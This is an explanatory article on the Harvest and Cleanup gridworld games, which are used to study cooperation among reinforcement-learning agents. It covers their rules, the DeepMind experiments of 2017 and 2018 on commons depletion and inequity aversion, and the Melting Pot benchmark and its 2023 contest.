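# Harvest and Cleanup: two gridworld games for studying cooperation among learning agents

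## Harvest: the shared orchard and the 2017 experiment

Harvest and Cleanup are two games that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built in 2017 and 2018 to study how cooperation arises or fails among agents that learn. Each is a gridworld, a simulated world of square cells in which players move one cell at a time. Players score by collecting apples. In Harvest, players who pick too fast destroy the orchard they share. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river.

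Both games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) gives a version in which two suspects serve one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Testifying takes a year off a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so two rational suspects both testify and serve two years each instead of one.

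Harvest models a common-pool resource, and Cleanup models a public good. The political economist Elinor Ostrom classified goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Fisheries, forests and groundwater basins are hard to keep people from using, and every user depletes them. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, calls these common-pool resources. Public goods, such as national defense or weather forecasts, are just as hard to keep people from using, but one person's use takes little or nothing from anyone else. People are tempted to take too much of a common-pool resource and to free ride on a public good, which means enjoying it without helping to provide it.

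In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is a single choice, but a fisher who spares the stock does so by degrees over a whole season, with only partial knowledge of what the other boats are doing. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore moved to games in which cooperation is a property of an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The agents had to learn their policies through reinforcement learning, starting with random actions and finding out by trial and error which ones brought the most reward.

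One of their games, Gathering, is the forerunner of Harvest. Two agents collect apples, and either can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while. Firing earns no reward, but the agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and much less when apples were plentiful. Apples grow back after a fixed delay no matter how many the agents pick, so the agents can't permanently deplete the supply.

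### The rules of the orchard

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) removed that guarantee in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* and called the result "the commons game". Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) introduced the name Harvest in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Their version replaces the beam with fines.

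A player in the 2017 game sees 20 cells ahead and 10 to each side. Each apple it picks earns a reward of 1. At every step it moves in one of four directions, turns left or right, stands still, or fires a "time-out beam" that removes any player in its path for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either player's reward, but the target misses 25 steps of picking and the shooter spends time chasing and aiming. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and then the orchard resets.

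At each step, the chance that an empty site grows a new apple depends on how many apples are within two cells of it. The chance is 0 with no apples nearby, 0.01 with one or two, 0.05 with three or four, and 0.1 with more than four. An apple therefore takes an average of 10 steps to regrow with five apples nearby, 20 steps with three, and 100 with one. With none nearby, the site stays empty until the episode ends.

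A slightly larger example, an isolated plus-shaped clump of five sites, shows where the dilemma comes from. Every site in the clump lies within two cells of every other. The average number of new apples per step is the number of empty sites times the chance that an apple grows at each.

| Apples standing | Empty sites | Chance at each site | New apples per step, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
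| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The clump is most productive with three apples standing. If players then pick only what regrows, it yields an apple every ten steps until the episode ends. A player who takes one of the three gains an extra apple at once, but the clump then needs about 33 steps to get back to three, and in that time it would have yielded about three apples. A player with the clump to itself therefore loses by taking the extra apple. If twelve players share the clump equally, the one who takes the extra apple keeps all of it and bears about a quarter of an apple of the loss. Perolat and colleagues start from this economic argument, that people go on taking as long as their own share of the damage is smaller than their own gain. A single player who understands this cannot avoid the loss by holding back, since the others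 will pick what it leaves.

### Four measures of a group

An agent's own score reveals little about the state of the orchard, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four properties of the whole group.

Efficiency is the total reward of all players divided by the number of steps. Sustainability is the average step at which players collect their apples. Sustainability is near 500 when players pick steadily through a 1,000-step episode, and far lower when they strip the orchard early.

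Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual statistic for income inequality. The coefficient is the sum of the absolute differences in reward over all ordered pairs of players, divided by twice the number of players times the total reward. Equality is 1 when everyone earns the same and, with twelve players, one twelfth when a single player earns everything.

Peace is the average number of players who are not in time-out. Each hit puts a player in time-out for 25 steps, so forty hits in a 1,000-step episode lower peace by one.

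### Plenty, collapse and recovery

The agents learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network, here a small one, estimates the long-run reward that will follow each available action. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the highest estimate for the next step. Each future reward is discounted by 1% per step, so an apple 100 steps away is worth a little over a third of an apple now. The agent takes either the action with the highest estimate or a random one, and the share of random actions fell from 100% at the start of training to 10%. The agents learned independently. Each had its own network, learned only from its own reward, and treated the other agents as a changing part of its environment.

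An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible policy. Sustainable harvesting was not guaranteed, because the map was small enough that a single player moving at random could sometimes strip it of apples.

Groups on a large open map went through three phases. In the first, which lasted until about episode 900, apples were plentiful. The agents wandered, picked the apples they came across, and collected nearly as many as they ever would. They learned to head for dense patches. They also found no use for the beam and mostly stopped firing it, so peace rose.

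Then each agent learned to harvest as fast as it could, which left the apples no time to regrow. At the worst point of this collapse, the orchard was bare about 500 steps into a typical episode, and the agents gathered less than half as many apples as they had when they acted at random.

Recovery began with fighting, around episode 1,500. Where apples were very scarce, agents discovered that hitting a rival left more for themselves. They then gradually began to fire where apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their levels before the collapse.

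Perolat and colleagues attribute this to a drop in the number of pickers. Every hit takes a harvester out of the orchard for 25 steps. With enough hits, so few players are at work at any moment that they can pick freely without emptying the orchard. No agent received a reward for protecting the apples, and the recovery was a side effect of each agent firing to get more for itself.

The main evidence is a run in which the researchers switched the beam off. Sustainability ended considerably lower, and the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode was over. This shows that the beam mattered but doesn't quite isolate why, because agents without a beam also can't guard a patch. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) later varied the number of players itself in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained self-interested learners on Commons Harvest, a later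 version of the game, and added players one at a time. All five training runs kept up good harvests with two to four players, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven, which fits the explanation well.

It is harder to judge how reliable the 2017 curves are. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that published the paper, asked how many runs the researchers had averaged, but the published caption still doesn't include the number.

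### Territory and inequality

Economists' standard remedy for an overused commons is to give it an owner. An owner who overharvests bears the whole loss, as the lone agent on the small map did. To see whether ownership could emerge by itself, Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents fire the beam. That agent learned to hold a territory. It stayed within a smaller part of the map than the others, drove intruders off, generally kept its own patch healthy, and collected more apples than any other agent. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining map.

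People who use common resources do something similar. Perolat and colleagues cite fishing communities that divide up the water, and laboratory experiments by Marco Janssen and Ostrom in which people playing a comparable game voluntarily split the resource into territories.

In a further set of runs, all twelve agents could fire, and the researchers varied the walls across four maps, each with four regions of apples. On two maps, every region had a single entrance. The third had extra entrances, and the fourth had no interior walls. The easier it was to keep others out, the more unequal the rewards became. On the single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn how to defend a region took far more than the rest. The others eventually caught up where the regions were equally rich, but never did where one region had denser apples, which therefore regrew faster. On the maps with several entrances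 or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage.

So the beam could preserve apples while also concentrating them among a few agents. The efficiency and sustainability metrics alone would not have shown this inequality.

### Who gains from tagging

Perolat and colleagues used a graph from the economist Thomas Schelling to see what an individual agent stood to gain. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, although most would have accepted a rule requiring everyone to wear one. It considers choices between two options where a person's payoff from each option depends only on how many others choose each one.

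A Schelling diagram has two curves, one for each option a player can choose. The horizontal axis shows how many other players have chosen, say, to cooperate, and the height of each curve shows what a player choosing that option earns. If one curve is above the other everywhere, that option earns more whatever the others do, and self-interested players will all end up choosing it. A third line shows the group's average payoff. If self-interested players end up anywhere other than its highest point, the group earns less than it could.

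Most studies of social dilemmas plot a cooperator against a defector. For this experiment Perolat and colleagues plotted agents that tag others with the beam against agents that do not, with the number of non-taggers along the bottom. After 3,000 episodes of training, the taggers' curve was higher everywhere. Tagging was the better choice for each agent regardless of the rest, so the stable outcome is that all twelve tag. But the group's average peaked with seven non-taggers and five taggers. (The same NIPS reviewer looked at the graph and thought six non-taggers gave the higher value.)

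Whether the number is six or seven, a group in which every agent tags does worse than a mixed group. A group with no taggers also does worse than the best mix. Tagging is therefore hard to classify as either cooperation or defection. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues could treat it as defection because it only took apples away from a rival. In the orchard, a few taggers benefit everyone by thinning out the crowd, but no agent has a reason to be one of those who refrain from tagging.

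The incentives also changed as the agents learned. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of both kinds of agent. After 3,000 episodes, if there were already more than five non-taggers, the same replacement raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers.

### Exclusion and restraint

Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error without advanced cognition may sometimes be enough to sustain a commons. Their agents could not bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official, yet the orchard sometimes recovered.

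That is correct for this game, since nobody programmed the agents to fight over apples or hold territory, and both behaviors kept apples growing. The experiment supports the conclusion that learners look after a resource once they can keep others away from it, which economists already expected, as the researchers acknowledge. This is a much weaker result than agents learning to share a commons the way villagers do when they agree to graze fewer sheep. On the open map, the orchard recovered because some agents were always out of play. The clearest cases of careful harvesting were the agent alone on its map and the only agent with a tagging beam, and both had the resource more or less to themselves. The designers provided the means of exclusion by putting a beam in the game and, for the clearest demonstration of territory, giving it to only one agent.

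People in Ostrom's experiments also overharvested when they were isolated and anonymous. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more together, although standard game theory predicts that talk without enforcement should change nothing. The 2017 agents had no way to talk to each other, which is one reason to be wary of applying the result to human societies. The NIPS reviewer quoted above also had doubts about this, and found it unclear what such a simplified model could add about human cognition.

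Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, started from the absence of voluntary restraint in Harvest and gave the agents reputations. Ten agents played, each with its own deep Q-network and a time-out beam. Each used fixed rules to form opinions of the players it could see. Eating one of the last two apples in view counted against a player, and standing next to such an apple without eating it counted in its favor. An observer that could see no apples lowered its opinion of every player in view. Firing at a player in good standing also counted against the shooter, but firing at one with a bad reputation did not. Agents then gossiped by averaging their opinions with those of others within a set distance. A player's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, went into its reward at every step.

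Agents with reputations ended up with more than 110 apples each per episode, while agents without them peaked near 67 early in training and then sank to about 50. The sustainability score of the agents without reputations also fell, from roughly 480 to 260, which means they were picking apples earlier and earlier in the episode and leaving little for later.

That baseline also bears on the 2017 result. The baseline agents had the beam and spent more time knocked out of the game than the agents with reputations did, yet Wu reports no recovery over 10,000 episodes of training. The map, the number of players and their field of view all differed from the original, so this isn't a failed replication, but Wu's result suggests that fighting lets the orchard recover only under some conditions.

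The results also depended on how far gossip traveled. When opinions reached the whole population, harvest and sustainability were highest, and the agents aimed their beams most accurately at players with bad reputations. Equality was lower, possibly because a player with a bad reputation could not escape it anywhere and suffered one time-out after another. When gossip reached only nearby players, most of the gain in sustainability remained and equality did not fall.

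The agents in this study learned to leave apples uneaten, but they had a strong incentive to do so. A perfect reputation gave an agent a reward of 1 per step, as much as eating an apple at every step, while a successful agent ate about 110 apples in 1,000 steps. The researchers had also decided in advance which acts deserved praise or blame, and the agents always passed on their opinions truthfully. Wu names both as limitations and leaves open what would happen if agents could lie about their competitors.

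## Cleanup: the polluted river and the 2018 study of fairness

In Cleanup, somebody has to stop picking apples and clean the river. Cleaning earns nothing, and the other players benefit whether they help or not. The 2017 orchard game required no such work; players could protect the apples by eating fewer of them or by driving rivals away. Hughes and colleagues introduced Cleanup in 2018. They gave learning agents a dislike of unequal rewards and tested whether this made them cooperate, both in Cleanup and in a revised version of Harvest.

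### The rules of the river

Five players share a map with an orchard and, some distance away, a river. Each apple is worth 1, and nothing else earns a positive reward. At every step, a new patch of waste has a 50% chance of appearing in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. At that level no apples grow. Every episode starts with waste just above this level, so nobody can score until someone cleans some of the river.

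Each player has a cleaning beam and a fining beam. The cleaning beam removes waste only a short distance ahead, so a player has to leave the orchard to use it, as *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) explains. The fining beam reduces its user's reward by 1 and its target's by 50, but only if it hits.

Hughes and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of apple growth, so readers have to reconstruct the exact rule. In the main text, they write that growth falls linearly as waste builds up and stops when the waste reaches saturation. In the supplement, they give the chance of a new apple as 0.125x, where x is the share of the river covered by waste. Taken literally, this formula would make apples grow fastest when the river is dirtiest.

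The 0.125 in the supplement is almost certainly the slope of a line relating apple growth to waste, judging by the open-source version of the game. Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques wrote that version with help from three of the 2018 researchers, according to the notes in timf34's copy of the code, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) gives its default settings. The chance of an apple appearing at each site is 0 when waste covers 40% of the river, and it rises in a straight line to 5% per step when the river is clean. The formula is 0.125 × (0.4 − x), where x is the fraction of the river covered by waste. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of the same form, but with a maximum of 3% and a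 cutoff at 32%.

Below saturation, waste appears at the same rate however clean the river is. Players therefore have to remove one patch every two steps on average to hold waste at either 10% or 30%, but apples grow three times as fast at 10%. A group does best by cleaning the river thoroughly and then removing new waste as it appears, though each player would prefer that others do this work.

### A revised Harvest

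Hughes and colleagues also changed the orchard game. The number of players fell from twelve to five, each player now saw a square of 15 by 15 cells centered on itself, and apples grew back at different rates.

| Apples within two cells | Chance of regrowth per step, 2017 | Chance of regrowth per step, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
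| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A site with one apple nearby now takes 200 steps on average to refill instead of 100, so agents lose more by stripping a patch down to its last apple. Very dense patches no longer regrow extra fast.

The larger change was that a fining beam replaced the time-out beam. A fined player stays in the orchard and can keep picking, so fighting no longer saves apples by reducing the number of pickers, as it did in 2017. A fine protects the orchard only if the fined player learns to behave differently. The change also brought the game closer to the laboratory experiments behind it, in which, as Perolat and colleagues had noted, people could pay a fee to lower another participant's score.

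### Fear, greed and the short term

Hughes and colleagues call both games social dilemmas, using a definition that works for many players and long episodes. They start with a Markov game, in which the next state depends on the current state, the players' actions and chance. They then define two non-overlapping sets of policies, one counting as cooperation and the other as defection.

Suppose that k of a player's companions cooperate and the rest defect. Let C(k) be what the player earns on average by cooperating too, and D(k) what it earns by defecting. With N players, the game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

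1. C(N − 1) > D(0): players earn more when all cooperate than when all defect.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): a cooperator earns more among cooperators than among defectors.
3. D(k) > C(k) when k is small, when k is large, or in both cases.

(The published formulas are inconsistent about whether k includes the player itself. The two-player examples in the supplement fit the version given here.)

Players defect out of fear of being exploited if defecting is the better choice when few others cooperate, and out of greed if it is the better choice when many do. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, since testifying shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the partner does. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other will go after a hare. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves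 loses face, and the only reason not to swerve is greed.

A sequential social dilemma is also *intertemporal* if, from any starting state and whatever the others are doing, the policy that earns the most over the next few steps is a defecting one. An agent that goes to clean the river gives up apples now for apples that appear later, mostly for other agents. This delay adds a learning problem to the conflict of interest, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to connect an act with consequences that arrive long afterwards.

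Checking the conditions requires values for C and D, which nobody can work out by hand for a game with thousands of possible situations. Hughes and colleagues instead trained agents in modified versions of the games that forced them to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the remaining agents a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to clean. They then measured how much cooperators and defectors earned in groups with different numbers of each, and plotted the results as Schelling diagrams.

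Both games met the definition. According to the notes to timf34's copy of the code, the diagrams show that an agent can almost always gain by defecting, but everyone's results get worse as more agents defect. Hughes and colleagues write that this proves the games are social dilemmas, though strictly it proves this only for these two ways of playing. Barring an agent from sparse patches is one of many ways to define a cooperator, and a different restriction could produce different curves.

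### Envy and guilt in numbers

Hughes and colleagues objected to the obvious way of getting agents to cooperate, which is to reward each one for the group's total. They argued that this assumes the altruism they wanted to explain. They added that it rewards agents for apples they had no part in producing, which makes it hard to learn which actions were useful and can leave some agents doing nothing.

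They turned instead to a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often give up money to make outcomes more equal. If player i earns rᵢ and the others earn rⱼ, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other players. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead, and the second how far they are behind. α is the strength of disadvantageous inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues loosely compare to envy, and β that of advantageous inequity aversion, which they compare to guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, so α should be larger than β.

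This formula suits games that are over in one move. In Harvest or Cleanup, players eat at different moments, and a comparison of rewards at a single step would show a large inequality whenever one of them happened to bite into an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards. Each player has a running total eᵢ, which fades a little at every step and then goes up by whatever the player has just earned:

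eᵢ(now) = γλ × eᵢ(one step ago) + rᵢ(now)

Here γ is the usual discount on future rewards and λ is a setting that controls how quickly the past fades. An agent's reward at each step is then its actual reward minus the two penalties, with e in place of r inside the sums. (The formula as printed has a wrong index in the guilt term, which should be eᵢ − eⱼ as in the original model.)

Suppose five agents have smoothed rewards of 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0, with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. Each high earner is 10 ahead of two others, a total of 20, so it loses 0.05 × 20 / 4 = 0.25. Each low earner is 10 behind three others, a total of 30, so it loses 5 × 30 / 4 = 37.5. The agents incur these penalties at every step while the gap lasts.

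The guilt penalty is small at each step, but it can add up to most of an apple's reward of 1. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) used agents of this kind with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so an apple's effect on the running total halves in about 11 steps. Under those settings, an agent that is ahead of everyone and eats one more apple loses 0.05 at once and gradually less afterwards, for a total of about 0.84 if it stays ahead.

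An envious agent can reduce its penalty most quickly by fining a higher earner. If a low earner in the example hits one of the high earners, the target's smoothed reward drops from 10 to −40. The shooter loses 1 reward for firing, but its penalty falls from 37.5 to 28.75, and the reduction continues on later steps.

Hughes and colleagues first tried the model on three small games based on the Dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. Most people give between 10% and 50%, although they could keep everything. In the gridworld versions, two agents in separate rooms could press a button to hand over apples, create apples for the other, or destroy the other's apples. Agents without inequity aversion did not press the buttons. Guilty agents gave apples away even when this could only reduce their own harvest, and envious agents destroyed the richer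 player's apples even though they gained nothing by it.

### What each aversion achieved

Each agent learned independently, using a method called A3C. One part of the agent's neural network estimates future reward, and another part chooses actions. When an action turns out better than the estimate, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. Without inequity aversion, groups did badly in both games, and in Cleanup they collected almost nothing.

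Agents in Cleanup usually score zero. In *train_baseline might not working in cleanup environment*, the GitHub user joonleesky (2019) reported agents stuck at zero in the open-source version, and a contributor who had used the games at DeepMind replied that this was the normal score for A3C. Agents at the river can't see the apples that their cleaning produces, and they get no reward for it until they walk back to the orchard. If one agent learns to clean, the others eat so many of the apples that it stops cleaning.

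In groups of five guilty agents, by contrast, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples without needing fines. Envy gave no such benefit in Cleanup. Radke and colleagues later found that a similar division of labor was best for six agents, with two cleaning and four picking apples.

In Harvest, unlike in Cleanup, envy helped more than guilt. Guilt in all five agents improved harvest and sustainability slightly. A single envious agent among five was enough for a much larger improvement, because it fined the others when they took too much.

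Each successful fine reduces the group's total reward by 51, the reward from 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues plotted apples eaten separately from collective return, and the gap between the two was huge. The envious groups saved the orchard but lost much of what it produced to fines. Hughes and colleagues call this "grossly inefficient" and note that people in laboratory experiments waste resources on punishment in a similar way.

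*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a collective reward of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for these agents, and higher totals for agents rewarded for influencing what others do.

The Cleanup result may be hard to reproduce. When joonleesky repeated the inequity aversion experiment with five random seeds, which make otherwise identical training runs differ, performance rose sharply in only one. This was a hobby project using code in which the maintainers had recently found bugs, so it is weak evidence about the original runs, but it suggests that a group of guilty agents can easily fail to discover cleaning.

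### Why timing matters

Inequity aversion could help by making a large lead less rewarding and by giving agents earlier feedback when they free ride. A free rider in Cleanup would normally see its reward fall only when the apples ran out, but one penalized for being ahead starts losing reward as soon as it takes the lead.

To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality. In Cleanup the delay removed the benefit of guilt, and in Harvest it removed the benefit of envy. This is the most informative experiment in the study, because it suggests that much of the benefit comes from the early warning. If the preference for equality worked simply by changing the agents' goals, its benefit should have held up better under a delay.

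It also helps explain why the games need different motives. A guilty agent in Cleanup can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for the players it is ahead of. Agents learn this connection quickly by trial and error. Harvest has no comparable act. Leaving an apple alone may or may not help another player, depending on which apples are nearby and who gets to them, so guilt is an unreliable guide to restraint. A fine works better there because it punishes an overharvester when and where it overharvests. In Cleanup, a fine can make free riding unpleasant, but it doesn't show the free rider that it should clean.

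The supplement adds a mathematical argument. Suppose x of N players cooperate, and in the short run a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount, d. The group's average is then d − (d − c)x/N. A guilty defector loses β times its lead over this average, which leaves it with d − β(d − c)x/N. A cooperator loses nothing because it is never ahead of the average. When βx/N is greater than 1, cooperating earns a higher reward than defecting, even in the short run.

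So guilt affects defectors only when some other agents cooperate, because a defector surrounded by defectors is not ahead of anyone. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents in Cleanup learn some cleaning early, since no one can score otherwise, while agents in Harvest first learn to grab apples. Harvest therefore starts with no cooperators for defectors to feel guilty about, but with many defectors for other agents to envy. If the envious agents fine defectors more than cooperators, defecting becomes the worse choice for at least some of the group. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Agents may avoid fines by showing restraint, and agents that fine have reason to leave each other alone for fear of retaliation.

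The argument is plausible, but the experimental values don't quite satisfy it. The condition βx/N > 1 requires β above 1, and the best value in the experiments was 0.05. Smoothing makes up much of the difference, because a steady lead builds up in the running totals and raises the effective weight to β/(1 − γλ). With the settings from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, the effective weight is 0.84, still slightly too low. The argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size. Hughes and colleagues also did not test the effect of changing which behavior the agents learned first, so this part of the explanation remains a hypothesis.

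### Guilty agents among selfish ones

The researchers acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". Guilt led agents to solve Cleanup only when a large proportion of the group had it, since an agent without guilt can stay in the orchard and benefit from others' cleaning. It is therefore unclear where such a motive would come from. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Jane Wang and others that let evolution set the strength of agents' motives. Altruistic motives could evolve when the fitness of group members was linked, but not when each agent's fitness depended only on its own reward.

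Hughes and colleagues also chose by hand how many agents would be averse to inequality, and they list this as another setting that must be chosen well. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* studied agents that preferred different ratios between their own reward and that of others. According to Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, groups with varied preferences earned more in Cleanup than groups in which all agents had the same preference.

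Fair-minded agents may also fail to find the most productive arrangement. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* tested guilty agents in a two-player Cleanup on small maps, without fining. They found apples but competed for them. Agents that could learn to pay each other did better: one cleaned, while the other picked nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Inequity aversion penalizes the difference in harvest between a cleaner and a picker, but payment can compensate the cleaner for it.

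Finally, an agent has to know what the others earn. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the smoothed reward of every player at each step, including players outside its 15-by-15 view. Human groups rarely have such complete information, and companies that train agents separately might not want to share their agents' rewards.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tested agents that estimate one another's rewards instead. The agents saw only a small part of the map, but their estimates still correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. Problems arose with an added look-ahead, in which an agent also judged how promising the other's next view of the map was. In Cleanup, agents without memory that knew the true rewards collected 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it. Each agent had learned only from its own part of the map, so it misjudged the value of the other's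 surroundings and responded to an inequality that did not exist.

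## Both games in Melting Pot and SocialJax

The 2017 and 2018 experiments scored agents with the same partners they had trained with. Agents that train together for millions of steps can learn habits that work only in their own group. For example, an agent may stay in the orchard because it has learned that a particular partner always cleans the river, and it will earn nothing in a group where nobody cleans. So a high training score can't show whether an agent has learned to cooperate or has only adapted to its partners.

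Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a set of tests for how well agents perform among others they never encountered in training. Their example is a manufacturer of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to drive well in both cases, among unfamiliar human drivers and rival brands.

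### Testing agents on strangers

Melting Pot separates a game's map and rules, called the substrate, from its players. Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. Melting Pot's researchers train a background population of bots, which the agents never meet during training. A test scenario then puts some of the agents in a game with some of the bots, and the agents can't learn during the test.

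In a resident test, the agents outnumber the bots and have to keep cooperating despite a few unfamiliar players. In a visitor test, the agents are the minority and have to work out the bots' conventions and fit in. The 2021 version also had a test without bots, in which every player was a copy of the same agent. In Cleanup, seven copies of an agent that only picks apples would soon run out of apples, because none of them would clean the river.

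The score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the bots. Researchers rescale it so that the worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained on the test scenario.

Each test draws agents at random to fill the seats, and the same agent can take several seats in one game. This penalizes groups with fixed roles. Suppose two of seven trained agents always clean and five always pick apples, much like the division of labor among the guilty agents of 2018. A test that draws four agents then has a (5/7)⁴ chance, or about 26%, of including no cleaner. Agents do better if they watch the others and take whichever job needs doing.

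### Clean Up and three kinds of Commons Harvest

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Its version of Cleanup, spelled Clean Up, has seven players instead of five. It replaces the fining beam with a time-out beam that removes its target for 50 steps, so players can again remove rivals, as in the 2017 orchard. Each player sees nine cells ahead, one behind and five to either side.

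Commons Harvest also has seven players, and its orchard is more fragile than in earlier versions. An empty site has a 2.5% chance per step of growing an apple if three or more apples are within two cells, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one, and zero with none. A site with one apple nearby therefore takes 1,000 steps on average to refill, compared with 200 in the 2018 version.

The game comes with three maps:

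- In Commons Harvest: Open, anyone can reach every patch, so the apples last only if all players hold back.
- In Commons Harvest: Closed, the apples are in rooms that a single player can defend.
- In Commons Harvest: Partnership, defending a room takes two players. Each has to trust the other to guard an entrance and to leave enough apples for regrowth.

The Closed map repeats the exclusion and inequality that Perolat and colleagues studied. Agapiou and colleagues point out that players could take turns in the rooms instead, but had never seen agents learn to do so. The Melting Pot score wouldn't reward turn-taking either, because it is an average and doesn't depend on how evenly the agents share the apples.

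### Two tests and the first results

In one Clean Up scenario, four agents under test join three bots that eat apples and never clean. The agents have to do all the cleaning without letting the bots eat all the apples. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four agents clean at the same time, which makes apples grow so fast that the bots can't finish them before the agents get back to the orchard.

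A similar scenario in open Commons Harvest puts five agents with two bots that strip patches bare but never fire the beam, because the designers penalized them for firing during training. The five agents need to restrain themselves and hit any bot that comes too close to a patch, since restraint alone would leave more apples for the bots to destroy.

Agapiou and colleagues ran three standard learning algorithms on every substrate, training each agent for a billion steps. They also trained "prosocial" versions, in which the agents shared their rewards. In Clean Up, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random. In the free-rider scenario, even exploiters that had trained on that scenario for a billion steps did no better than random. The exploiters learned only from their own rewards, and they probably failed for the same reason that selfish agents failed in 2018, which is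 that cleaning brings no reward until apples have grown.

Prosocial agents also did best in the Open and Partnership versions of Commons Harvest, but they did worse than selfish agents across the whole suite. Leibo and colleagues had found in 2021 that some prosocial agents had only met cooperators, so they learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them at test time.

These results date from 2021 and 2022 and come from standard methods that the researchers had not carefully tuned, so they are a starting point for comparison but don't show what agents can do now. The rescaled scores can also make a mediocre agent look strong when the exploiter does as badly as the random agent, because the top of the scale then no longer represents good play.

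### The 2023 contest

In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran a public contest on four Melting Pot games: Clean Up, a Prisoner's Dilemma arena, a game about claiming territory, and Allelopathic Harvest. Allelopathic Harvest is a different game from Harvest. Sixteen players plant berries in three colors. Berries ripen faster when more of them share a color, but players prefer different colors. The difficulty is agreeing on a color and getting players to do the planting. Unlike in Harvest, players can't destroy the crop by eating too much.

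Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that more than 600 people took part in the contest. Teams could practice on 22 published scenarios, but the final ranking used 51 others with bots they had not seen. Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best earlier baseline.

The winning team, Marlshmallows, had written its agents' rules by hand. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents began each game of Clean Up by lining up side by side at the west wall to identify their teammates, since they could communicate only through visible actions. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others at the wall became full-time pickers. A cleaner left the river for the orchard if it had seen no waste for 20 steps or if enough other players were in the water. The threshold was two other players for one cleaner and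 three for the second, so that they didn't both leave at once. A cleaner went back to cleaning after three steps without an apple in sight.

The team monkey_king used a similar line-up at the river and assigned roles by the number of teammates present. With three, one cleaned and two ate. With four or more, one cleaned all the time, another cleaned when apples ran short, and the rest ate.

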